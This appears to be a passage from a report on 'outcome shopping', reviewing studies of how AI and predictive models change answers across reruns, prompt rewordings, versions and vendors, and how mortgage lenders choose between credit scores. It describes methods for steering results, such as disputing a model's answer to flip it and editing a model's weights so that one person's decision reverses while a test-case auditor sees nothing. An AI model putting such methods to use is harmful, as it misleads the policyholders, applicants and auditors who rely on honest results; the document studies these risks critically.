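Economists have studied a similar problem in the bond market. A company that issues bonds pays agencies to rate them, and has often been able to see a preliminary rating before deciding whether to publish it. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled agencies that report honestly to issuers who shop among them. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), they found that noisier ratings give issuers more opportunity to take advantage of naive investors. This fits the arithmetic for scores, in which doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain from selection.

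Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the issuer's incentives, and trusting ones, who take published ratings at face value. In their model, two competing agencies often produce a less efficient market than a single agency. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to find a favourable one. A 2008 agreement in New York made issuers pay for ratings upfront. In the model, upfront payment removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping, so preventing that would also require agencies to disclose every rating. AI vendors already charge for each run whatever the answer, so the insurer's position is like that of an issuer after the agreement.

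Issuers can shop for ratings even when investors expect them to hide bad ones. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) compares two markets with such investors. In the first, investors can see which ratings an issuer has bought, but not how high they are. The issuer then publishes all of them, because investors would assume that any missing rating was low. In the second, investors cannot see the purchases. Issuers can hide a low rating there because investors don't know whether a missing rating was low or was never bought.

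In one of their numerical examples, 40% of projects are good and each rating is right 90% of the time. An issuer that gets a high first rating secretly buys a second one 68% of the time, and publishes it only if it is also high. An investor who took a lone high rating at face value would put the chance of a good project at 86%, but in the model the chance is 71% after accounting for hidden ratings. Investors who use the 71% figure will be right on average and lose nothing overall. However, the chance is 86% if the issuer bought only one rating and 40% if it is hiding a low one, and investors cannot tell these issuers apart. Some money therefore goes to projects that the hidden rating showed were not worth funding.

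Issuers in this model would often be better off if they could promise not to shop, because investors also discount issuers who don't shop. But they cannot keep that promise unless ratings are expensive. In the same example, if investors believed an issuer had bought only one rating, the issuer would gain by secretly buying a second whenever it cost less than about 20% of the investment. A 20-cent rerun of an AI model on a claim worth thousands of dollars costs a far smaller share of the amount at stake. The rating agencies prefer secrecy because they can charge more for a rating that the issuer can hide.

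Bond investors seem to allow for shopping. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found evidence of it in corporate bonds, especially complex ones that are hard to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher yields on them. A policyholder whose claim is denied has no price to adjust in this way. An appeal body can give less weight to an AI answer when it doesn't know how many times the insurer ran the AI, but it still has to decide whether the insurer pays.

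Sangiorgi and Spatt suggest that requiring issuers to disclose that a preliminary rating exists may work as well as requiring them to disclose the rating itself. By the same reasoning, if an insurer had to report that it ran a model five times but showed only one result, a "deny", a sceptical reviewer would assume that the other four were "pay". This depends on the reader being sceptical. The trusting investors that Bolton and colleagues describe draw no conclusion from a missing rating, and many policyholders probably wouldn't either. American regulators proposed a rule in 2009 requiring disclosure of preliminary ratings, but never adopted it.

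Showing several outputs doesn't solve the problem if the reported number of runs could still be false. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that someone selecting from a large body of evidence does best by presenting a subset that looks like an honest sample would if their claim were true. An insurer could show four "deny" answers and one "pay", which looks more honest than five denials. On the burst-pipe file, collecting them would take about 13 runs on average and cost less than $3. The paper also warns that when data is cheap, people may gather too much of it to persuade others.

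An honest chooser therefore needs a way to prove that there were no other runs. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who publicly commits to one test and can then run more in private. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can prove that they have hidden nothing by running that many, even if some reveal nothing, and disclosing every result. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the maximum and the sender could gain from showing extra results selectively, the sender always does worse than if they could have promised to run no more tests. An insurer with ordinary access to a model is in this second position, because nobody outside the company knows how many 20-cent reruns it was willing to buy.

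## How often the answer changes with another run, wording, version or vendor

The burst-pipe file's 30% chance of "deny" is made up, but researchers have measured how often real models change their answers on the same case. Their experiments show how much opportunity someone would have to shop for an outcome, but not how often people do it in practice, because none of the researchers observed an insurer, an employer or a court choosing among outputs.

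The experiments count changes in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare. One common measure is how often two runs on the same case disagree. If one of two possible answers has a chance p of coming up, two runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

For the burst-pipe file this is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. An average rate of 9% over many cases could mean that every case is slightly uncertain, or that a few are close to a coin toss and the rest never change.

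### Running the same request again

The most recent measurements come from hiring. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models each score 572 CVs from 11 occupations seven times, changing nothing between runs. Each model judged a CV on the same seven criteria, and a fixed formula turned those judgments into a score out of 100. They averaged the seven scores and put the top five CVs from each pool of 41 to 65 on a reference shortlist. They then counted how often a CV on that list missed the top five in a single run.

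| Model | Standard deviation of one CV's score | "Fit" or "not fit" labels that differed from the CV's usual one | Shortlisted CVs that missed the top five in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| Jev | 0.50 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The first two are general-purpose language models from OpenAI. Jev and Laya are a newer kind, called decision models. Like a spam filter or a credit model, they return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

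With GPT-6.1 Sol, about one of the five shortlisted applicants would have lost their place in a typical run, even though a CV's score moved by only a point or two. Applicants ranked around fifth often have nearly the same score, so a small change can alter who makes the shortlist. Some of the changes came from ties at the cut-off, which were more common with the two GPT-6 models because they score more coarsely. An employer could probably avoid part of the problem by using a finer scale, but it could not do so by lowering the temperature, because these models accept only the default setting when reasoning is on.

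An employer that kept the highest score from five runs for a favoured applicant would raise that applicant's score by about 4.8 points with GPT-6 Luna, 1.7 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.6 with Jev, if the scores follow a bell curve. Near the cut-off, even 1.7 points could move the applicant up several places.

Other decision models seem to be about as steady as Jev. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) sent 50 requests repeatedly to five of them and got the same choice 96% to 100% of the time. But they are less accurate on questions that need reasoning. On a test of picking the better of two answers, the best decision model was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. An institution that switched to a decision model to stop its results from varying might therefore make more mistakes on its difficult files.

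*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) also tested a model on comparing two answers. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, judged two other models' answers to each of 500 prompts and declared a winner or a tie. Yorke set the temperature to 0, fixed the model version and ran the whole test three times on the same day. On average, the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts between any two runs. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

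A reviewer who looked only at an insurer's overall denial rate would miss this kind of variation. The rate could stay at 16% even if the insurer denied different policyholders each time it reran its files.

Yorke's figure is probably higher than it would be for a choice between "pay" and "deny", because a result can also move into or out of a tie. Most of the changes were on close comparisons. When the two answers had tied in a separate run, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time. For the two widest margins, the figure was about 5%.

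Reasoning seems to have added to the variation. Reruns changed 2% to 7% of outcomes when GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, compared with 18% to 21% when it reasoned first. But the verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, and GPT-4.1 called more than twice as many ties under the simplest version.

The medical study *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the variation is spread across cases. It tested an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. The agent assessed a fictional patient, ordered tests, reconsidered the case after seeing the results, prescribed treatment and wrote up the visit. The researchers ran each of 16 patients through it ten times and recorded six yes-or-no actions, such as whether to admit the patient. With the main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs on the same patient disagreed about an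 action 8.7% of the time.

All of that 8.7% came from 21 of the 96 combinations of patient and action, as the other 75 came out the same way in all ten runs. Among those 21, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 42% for the burst-pipe file. Someone who made ten runs could therefore have chosen either answer on 22% of the decisions, but would have had no choice on the rest. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately included clear, intermediate and borderline patients, so the share of decisions that vary could be quite different in an ordinary hospital.

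The rate also varied by action, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution about controlled drugs. The agent had no criteria for when to advise caution, and Bellibatlu and colleagues think this vagueness may explain some of the disagreement. An insurer that asks a model whether a leak was "sudden" without defining the word might have the same problem, in which case defining it would help more than running the model again.

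Across six models, the average disagreement ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. Neither size nor vendor predicted how consistent a model was. Setting the temperature to 0 removed all disagreement from three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. On a model they reached through an outside company's servers, it reduced disagreement from 10.0% to 2.4%.

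### Earlier results on legal questions

Older models gave inconsistent answers to hard legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had a model condense 500 US federal appeals, each with one dissenting judge, into neutral summaries with the best arguments for both sides. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case, at temperature 0, which side should win. Claude 3.5 picked each side at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

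These figures look worse than the others partly because a question counted if even one of its 20 answers differed. On many questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave the less common answer only once or twice. That rarity would not protect a party whose opponent was shopping for outcomes, because the opponent needs only one favorable answer.

A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. A reviewer who reads only the chosen answer is therefore unlikely to find a fault in it. These were unusually close cases on which the judges had disagreed. A model's answers would presumably vary less on a routine dispute.

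The best-known example comes from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which a contractor's insurance cover depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about the word and described the results in a separate opinion. *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reports the results of asking ChatGPT his question 100 times. ChatGPT answered "yes" 68 times and "no" 18 times, and 14 times it said that the work could be landscaping under certain conditions. At that rate, someone who wanted a "no" would need between five and six attempts on average.

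The contributors also told ChatGPT that its "yes" was incorrect and asked again, and it answered "no". They tried this only once, but it suggests that a user may be able to change an answer by disputing it, without relying on luck.

In a later case Newsom argued that some variation between answers is useful, because ordinary people also use words in different ways, as a survey would show. According to the post, one model trained on one body of text is not a survey of many people. Even if Newsom is right, his argument supports reporting all 100 answers and does not support a lawyer who reports only one of the 18.

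### Rewording the request

A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still give a different one when the input changes slightly. Laya gave identical scores in all seven runs of the hiring study. But when Ul Haq and colleagues added a name to a shortlisted CV and changed nothing else, the CV dropped out of the top five 16% to 24% of the time. The effect was similar for names associated with every group, so much of it probably came from adding any name at all. An employer that couldn't get a new result by rerunning Laya might get one by changing the contents of the CV file.

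The order of the material can also change a model's verdict. Subramanian found that swapping the positions of two answers changed 8% to 13% of the strongest decision models' verdicts and 39% of a small model's. In the burst-pipe case, the equivalent would be moving the plumber's report from before the policyholder's statement to after it.

Part of any apparent effect of rewording a language model's instructions comes from running the model again. Yorke allowed for this by running every set of instructions at least twice. Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes, but only 6.7 percentage points of that went beyond what reruns alone would produce. Adding a sentence that described the task as coding assistance contributed 3.8 points. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, 28.2 points, mostly because results became ties.

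So an employee who makes small changes to a prompt is mostly just rerunning it, though rewording looks more respectable. Each extra run is still another chance to get a different outcome. Across Yorke's 17 runs, which used eight sets of instructions, only 26.4% of the prompts kept the same outcome.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting from the bench* that rewording insurance questions had much larger effects on older models. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered in each of 138 short scenarios, using nine wordings of the question. The scenarios were based on real policies and came from an earlier study of how people interpret insurance contracts. In one, a sculptor's bathtub leaks paint, and the home policy covers a sudden escape of water. The researchers took each verdict from the model's probabilities for the first word, so random draws did not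 affect the verdicts. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings.

That result exaggerates the problem for current models. The 15 models tested included GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and several not trained to follow instructions. None could reason before answering. Some wordings would also confuse people, such as one asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" could change the verdict. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping" by people with a stake in the result.

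### Rewording a whole analysis

The same freedom can change conclusions about thousands of documents at once. Social scientists often use language models to label texts, for example by marking which passages of a party manifesto are economically right-wing, and then test whether two groups differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call it LLM hacking when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. They treated human labels as the correct answers.

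By choosing among these models and a few paraphrases of each prompt, someone could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. Where there was a real effect, they could have hidden it in 98.1% of cases and made it appear significant in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

This is compatible with Yorke's result, in which individual verdicts changed but the overall score hardly moved. Reruns of one setup change verdicts in both directions, so the changes mostly cancel, whereas two models may lean in different directions on every text, and a person choosing between them can choose the lean. Tests of statistical significance also have a cut-off, so a small shift in the labels can change the reported conclusion. Mistakes were most common near that cut-off, where almost 70% of the conclusions were wrong.

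Honest researchers who chose one reasonable setup would also have reached the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk, so careful wording does little to protect them. A dishonest researcher can still exploit wording, because they need only one prompt that produces the result they want.

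Most LLM hacking concerns research rather than decisions about individuals. But an employer accused of discrimination might use a model to label ten years of performance reviews and give a court the resulting statistics. If the employer tried several models and submitted only the favourable analysis, as if it were the ordinary result, it would be outcome shopping.

### Changing the version or the vendor

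There is less evidence about version changes. Yorke ran the standard test in May 2026 and again in August, using a model name without a date, so OpenAI could have changed the model in between. About 19% of the outcomes changed. With the version fixed, 21.2% changed between runs on a single day in October, so the three-month gap seems to have changed no more outcomes than an ordinary rerun would.

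A new model can make a bigger difference. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a test of seven setups that had produced false findings with one model. Six of them did not produce them with the next eligible model to be released. The sample is small, but the result suggests that setups found by searching often depend on quirks of one model. An insurer that had searched for a prompt favouring denial might have to search again after each release.

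Models from different vendors can disagree widely. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) described patients in pain to 17 models, using 24 combinations of model and settings. For the same reference patient, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. The patient's race and sex made no detectable difference in any of 1,386 comparisons. Some of the gap between models may come from differences in prompt format, the software that ran the model, or other factors. A doctor who could switch between these setups for each patient would be able to vary all of these along with the model.

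In Yorke's test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of the outcomes, about twice as many as a rerun did, but moved the overall score by only 0.18 points. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% and lowered the score by 4 points. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, any two of the three models gave different answers to between 21% and 30% of the close legal questions.

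### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

If a predictive model returns the same score every time, someone who wants a different result has to find another model that passes as equally good. Chou and colleagues measured how many people this puts at risk through soft manipulation (searching among honestly trained models) and hard manipulation (editing the numbers inside a finished model).

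For soft manipulation, they varied choices an analyst might reasonably make: how to clean the data, which of six types of model to use, the model's settings, the random seed and how to adjust its probabilities. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. If the reference model scored 0.200, a tolerance of 1% would admit any model that scored 0.202 or less. The table shows the share of people whose decision at least one admissible model reversed. The earlier figures, which use a 1% tolerance, change considerably at other tolerances.

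| Dataset | 0.1% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 1% tolerance and four further checks | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US applicants for home-equity credit | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Florida defendants, predicting rearrest | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| US census records, predicting income | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit applicants | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The further checks tested how well a model ranked people by risk, whether its probabilities were right on average and across their range, and whether it treated one group significantly worse than the reference model did. Together they reduced the share of reversible decisions by a quarter to two-fifths. A stricter tolerance of 0.1% reduced the share to zero for home-equity credit, because no model came that close to the reference. For the German applicants, 12 models did, enough to reverse 41.5% of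 the decisions.

Someone choosing among models would need a different one for each person, so nobody could reverse all these decisions at once. But choosing a model for each case works for someone who wants a particular result in one lawsuit or one disputed loan.

Hard manipulation can reach almost everyone. Many predictive models work out a person's score as a weighted sum and then convert it into a probability:

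f(x) = ψ(θ · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers by which the model represents person x, θ is the list of weights, and ψ is a function that rises with the sum. To move only person i's sum by an amount d, someone has to find a change Δ in the weights that satisfies

Δ · φ(xᵢ) = d, and Δ · φ(xⱼ) = 0 for every other person j

These equations have a solution for any person and any d as long as no person's list of numbers can be built by adding up multiples of other people's. Large models usually meet this condition because they have so many weights. On the four datasets, Chou and colleagues found that this method could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they scored while keeping the Brier score within 1% of the reference model's. Everyone else's prediction stayed exactly the same, so an auditor who could only send the model test cases would see nothing odd.

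They also looked at the kind of evidence used in climate lawsuits. Their models estimated how much climate change had contributed to 380 days of extreme wildfire growth in California. Courts often ask whether a cause was more likely than not responsible, which means a contribution above 50%. For 69% of the days, soft manipulation at a 1% tolerance could produce a model that put the contribution above 50%. For 89% of the days, it could produce one that reversed the direction of the estimated effect. Both sides in a lawsuit could therefore often find a model to support them. With the further checks, these figures fell to 36% and 72%.

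An algorithm called Reconcile uses real outcomes to resolve disagreements between two models. It finds groups of people on whom the models disagree and corrects whichever model is further from the real outcomes for that group. On some datasets it resolved most disagreements in favour of the reference model, but on others it did not. On all four datasets, a model that someone had picked to reverse a decision prevailed 2.1 to 6.7 times as often as a rival picked at random.

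### Mistakes that models share

There is strong evidence that different vendors' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

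Newer language models and decision models also tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with three fast, cheap language models that marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" means different from the human markers, and the models tended to mark more harshly than people did, so some of these shared errors may reflect a different marking convention.

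Agreement between vendors' models can help or hurt the policyholder. An insurer that wants to avoid a clear "pay" decision will often get the same answer from the next vendor. But if the first model denies a claim because it misreads the plumber's report, a second opinion sought in good faith from another vendor may well repeat the mistake.

Models that share mistakes still disagree enough to leave plenty of room for shopping. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers, each using a different model and interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have missed the top quarter at all 20 employers. In the simulation about 20% did, some of them presumably because they were unsuitable. The other 80% or so made the top quarter according to at least one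 model, so a single employer with access to all 20 could have justified interviewing any of them by choosing which model to use. Five or six independent models would have put about the same share of applicants in at least one top quarter.

Models may also differ more on close cases than on clear ones. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, all three models gave inconsistent answers on only 24 of the 500 legal questions, about twice as many as chance would produce. On most of the questions where Gemini 1.5 gave both answers, Claude 3.5 always gave the same one. A chooser whose usual model always gives the same answer on a file could therefore look for a vendor whose model gives both, and rerun it.

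## Where institutions let users choose the model: mortgage scores and DNA evidence

Since 2026, US mortgage lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and turn them into bonds, have been able to choose between credit scores from two models for each loan, and they may look at both scores first. Prosecutors in a 2016 New York murder case made a similar choice when they turned to a second DNA program after the first had not linked the defendant to the crime. Outsiders could see that there were two models in both cases, so there is more evidence about these choices than about anyone quietly rerunning a chatbot.

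### Two credit scores for one borrower

The scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means the model predicts a lower risk of default. For nearly 30 years Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted scores from only one model, Classic FICO. Its new competitor, VantageScore 4.0, comes from a company owned by the three big American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. VantageScore also uses rent payments, where a record exists, and changes in a borrower's credit history over time (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*).

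The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, gives the history on its page *Credit Scores* (2026). A 2018 law required the agency to set up a process for approving newer models. In October 2022 it approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model, FICO 10T, and planned to make lenders deliver both scores with every loan, which would have left them no choice of score. But in July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. On 22 April 2026 it announced a limited rollout to approved lenders, and on 9 September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac opened the choice to all the lenders they buy loans from.

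Lenders choose the model loan by loan, but they must use the same one for every borrower on a loan. The two companies take the middle of the three bureaus' scores for each borrower, then use the lowest of those figures as the loan's score. Suppose one partner in a couple has a middle score of 690 under Classic FICO and 740 under VantageScore, while the other has 735 and 700. The loan's score is 690 under Classic FICO and 700 under VantageScore. If the lender could mix models, it could use 740 for one partner and 735 for the other, and the loan's score would be 735. The rule prevents this, but it doesn't stop a lender from choosing whichever model gives a sole borrower the higher score.

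### Looking at both scores first

Lenders can see the results before they commit to a model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026) says that lenders may obtain both scores through the companies' underwriting systems but need not deliver both. The bureaus have said they will provide VantageScore free to lenders that buy a FICO score.

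United Wholesale Mortgage (UWM), which lends through independent brokers, has promoted the ability to run a borrower's Classic FICO score and VantageScore at once, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Studies Credit-Report Changes To Cut Mortgage Costs*. UWM's chief executive, Mat Ishbia, described a borrower with a Classic FICO score of 701 and a VantageScore of 760, who saved $4,500 in fees on a $600,000 loan. Another customer, with scores of 573 and 652, went from "no loan to a loan". Mortgage Professional America's *VantageScore mortgages are saving borrowers money, but some experts see higher risks* reports both examples, which come from a sales event and are presumably among the more striking ones.

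A lender can also use VantageScore without choosing by outcome. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that Rocket Mortgage will make VantageScore its preferred model for eligible loans made directly to consumers. If Rocket used it for all of these loans regardless of the two scores, it would resemble an insurer that moves all its future claims to a new vendor. Rocket's broker division will keep offering both scores. Pennymac, another lender, requires reports with both scores for the VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders, so someone has both scores for those loans.

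Some lenders have adopted VantageScore 4.0 quickly. Finkelstein (2026), in *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*, reports that on 14 August more than 30% of the loans UWM and Rocket each sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used it. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37% of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software in September included a VantageScore. This figure includes applications where the lender looked at the score and then used Classic FICO.

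VantageScore's share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to the company's own figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. The size of that jump is uncertain because the 5% is hard to reconcile with Bolivar's report that lenders used VantageScore on more than 9% of mortgages securitized during the pilot, which ran from May to early September.

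### What happens to the meaning of a score

Lenders could compare the scores to learn more about a borrower, but the worry is that they will pass on only the higher one. In *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), of the actuarial firm Milliman, estimated what would happen if lenders always passed on the higher score. They used 45.2 million mortgages made between 2013 and 2023 for which both scores exist, and counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind.

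The average Classic FICO score was 755, the average VantageScore was 765, and the average of the higher score on each loan was 775. The midpoint of a loan's two scores averaged 760, 15 points below the average higher score. Since the midpoint is half the gap below the higher score, the two scores differed by about 30 points on average. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge by score bands that are mostly 20 points wide, so a typical gap is big enough to change the price.

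Glowacki and colleagues then sorted the same loans into those bands three times, by Classic FICO, by VantageScore and by the higher of the two scores. The table shows the default rates for five of the nine bands.

| Score band | Classic FICO | VantageScore | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 760–779 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
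| 780 and above | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

When lenders use the higher score, default rates within a score band are on average about 30% higher than under Classic FICO. The default rate for all 45.2 million loans stays at 3.3%, because the loans are the same and only their score bands change.

For example, Classic FICO puts about 2.97 million loans in the 680–699 band, of which 7.1% defaulted. Using the higher of Classic FICO and VantageScore moves 1.78 million of them into better bands, and 5.5% of those defaulted. About 1.19 million stay, with a default rate of 9.6%. Another 625,000 move up from lower bands because their VantageScores are higher, and 9.3% of those defaulted. The band's default rate rises to 9.5% because the loans that leave are safer than those that stay or join.

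Glowacki and colleagues found that borrowers with one low score and one high score default more often than borrowers with two high scores, so a low Classic FICO score helps predict default even when the borrower's VantageScore is high. A lender that delivers only the higher score withholds that information from the company taking on the risk, just as an insurer withholds information when it shows one "deny" and discards the "pay" answers.

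Choosing the higher score explains only part of the 30%. In the top band, the default rate is already 1.4% under VantageScore alone, because VantageScore puts many more people there than Classic FICO does. Most of the rise in that band therefore comes from switching to VantageScore, and little from choosing the higher score. That band would hold more than half of all loans if lenders used the higher score. Between 640 and 740, the two models have nearly the same default rates, so almost all of the increase there comes from choosing between them.

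The estimate also assumes that lenders obtain both scores on every loan and always deliver the higher one. In the Milliman data, doing so would have moved 15.8 million loans, or 35% of the total, into a better band. VantageScore's actual share of loans was a little over 20% in October, so lenders as a group were not yet taking full advantage of the choice. The assumption may become more accurate as more lenders adopt the new score, since a lender that ignores the cheaper option can lose customers to one that uses it.

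The data also includes only loans that lenders approved under Classic FICO. Nobody knows how often people like Ishbia's customer with a score of 573 would default, because until recently they didn't get these loans. The data starts in 2013, after the last housing crash. Glowacki and colleagues name no client or funder for the study. Milliman advises insurers and financial companies, some of which may have an interest in how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac price risk.

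### VantageScore's reply and the outside estimates

VantageScore has an obvious interest in arguing the other side. In *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026), its chief data scientist, Andrada Pacheco, accuses FICO of spreading misinformation to protect its monopoly. She argues that getting a different score from a different model does not make a borrower more likely to default. Two sound models can disagree, she writes, and the right way to compare them is to work out which scores correspond to the same default risk. She also points out that Congress and the FHFA deliberately chose competition.

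Pacheco is right that choosing a score leaves the borrower's own risk unchanged, and the constant 3.3% in Milliman's data is consistent with this. But Milliman's objection concerns what Fannie Mae can infer from a score of 700 when the lender has picked the higher of two scores. Matching the two models' scales doesn't solve this problem. Even if 700 meant exactly the same risk on both scales, across all borrowers, lenders would still pick VantageScore for the borrowers it happened to score higher and Classic FICO for the rest. Glowacki and colleagues repeated their analysis with matched score ranges that VantageScore itself had proposed, and reached the same conclusion.

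The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, separately estimates that the two-score system will reduce the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collect by $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion a year, according to Mortgage Professional America. Glowacki and colleagues cite the institute's estimate as a fall of 10% to 13%. The institute also re-examined VantageScore's claim to predict defaults better than Classic FICO, and found that most of the advantage disappeared after it corrected problems in the method. *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk*, a later Milliman report (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026), says that other researchers in the industry have reproduced the institute's main result.

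Despite this, the regulator did not withdraw the choice. Hollier and Ivey (2026) report in *Short Takes* that Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, dismissed concerns about this kind of selection in April.

### The fee change that made the choice worth more

For the first few months, upfront fees partly offset the advantage of a higher VantageScore. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge these fees as a percentage of the loan, based on the score band and the share of the property's value that the buyer borrows. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), dated 9 September, set every VantageScore band 20 points above the matching Classic FICO band. A VantageScore of 760 therefore led to the same fee as a Classic FICO score of 740.

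On 30 September the two companies published new fees that removed the difference. Bolivar reports that since 1 October the same score has carried the same fee, whichever model produced it. Pulte had written that two pricing grids made "zero sense" and that VantageScore would join the existing Classic FICO grid.

An executive at UWM gave the example of a borrower with a Classic FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Suppose this borrower takes out a 30-year loan of $300,000 to buy a home worth $375,000, and no other fees or waivers apply.

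| Score the lender uses | Fee rate | Upfront fee |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO, 642 | 2.25% | $6,750 |
| VantageScore, 708, on the September grid | 1.75% | $5,250 |
| VantageScore, 708, since 1 October | 1.375% | $4,125 |

Choosing VantageScore saved this borrower $1,500 under September's fees and saves $2,625 under the fees in force since October. The new fees made choosing the score more profitable, and many more lenders gained that option at the same time. Both changes probably contributed to the jump in VantageScore's share in October. In 2025, without official guidance, Glowacki and colleagues assumed that the Classic FICO bands would apply to both scores, and they now do.

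The old 20-point difference was a poor remedy, though, because it penalised lenders that used only VantageScore and reduced the gains of those that shopped without eliminating them. VantageScores in the Milliman data averaged only 10 points higher than Classic FICO scores, so a lender that used VantageScore on every loan would have had an average priced score of 745, compared with 755 under Classic FICO, and would often have paid too much. A lender that compared the scores could use VantageScore whenever it was more than 20 points higher and Classic FICO otherwise.

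Raising all the fees would have a similar flaw. Milliman has published a second paper on how much fees would have to change for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to collect the same total when lenders choose the score. Such an increase could cover the companies' losses from selected scores, but borrowers whose lenders had checked only one score would pay it too, even though their scores would be as informative as before.

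Baynes describes a tentative timetable that the FHFA announced on 24 November. FICO 10T would enter a pilot in December 2027 and become widely available in September 2028, replacing Classic FICO. Lenders would still be able to choose between FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. For a few months before the replacement, some lenders might be able to choose among all three scores.

### Is this outcome shopping?

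A lender that pulls both a Classic FICO score and a VantageScore, looks at them and delivers the higher one meets the first three conditions of outcome shopping. If its policy is instead to use VantageScore for every loan, it meets none of them, unless it makes exceptions when Classic FICO is higher.

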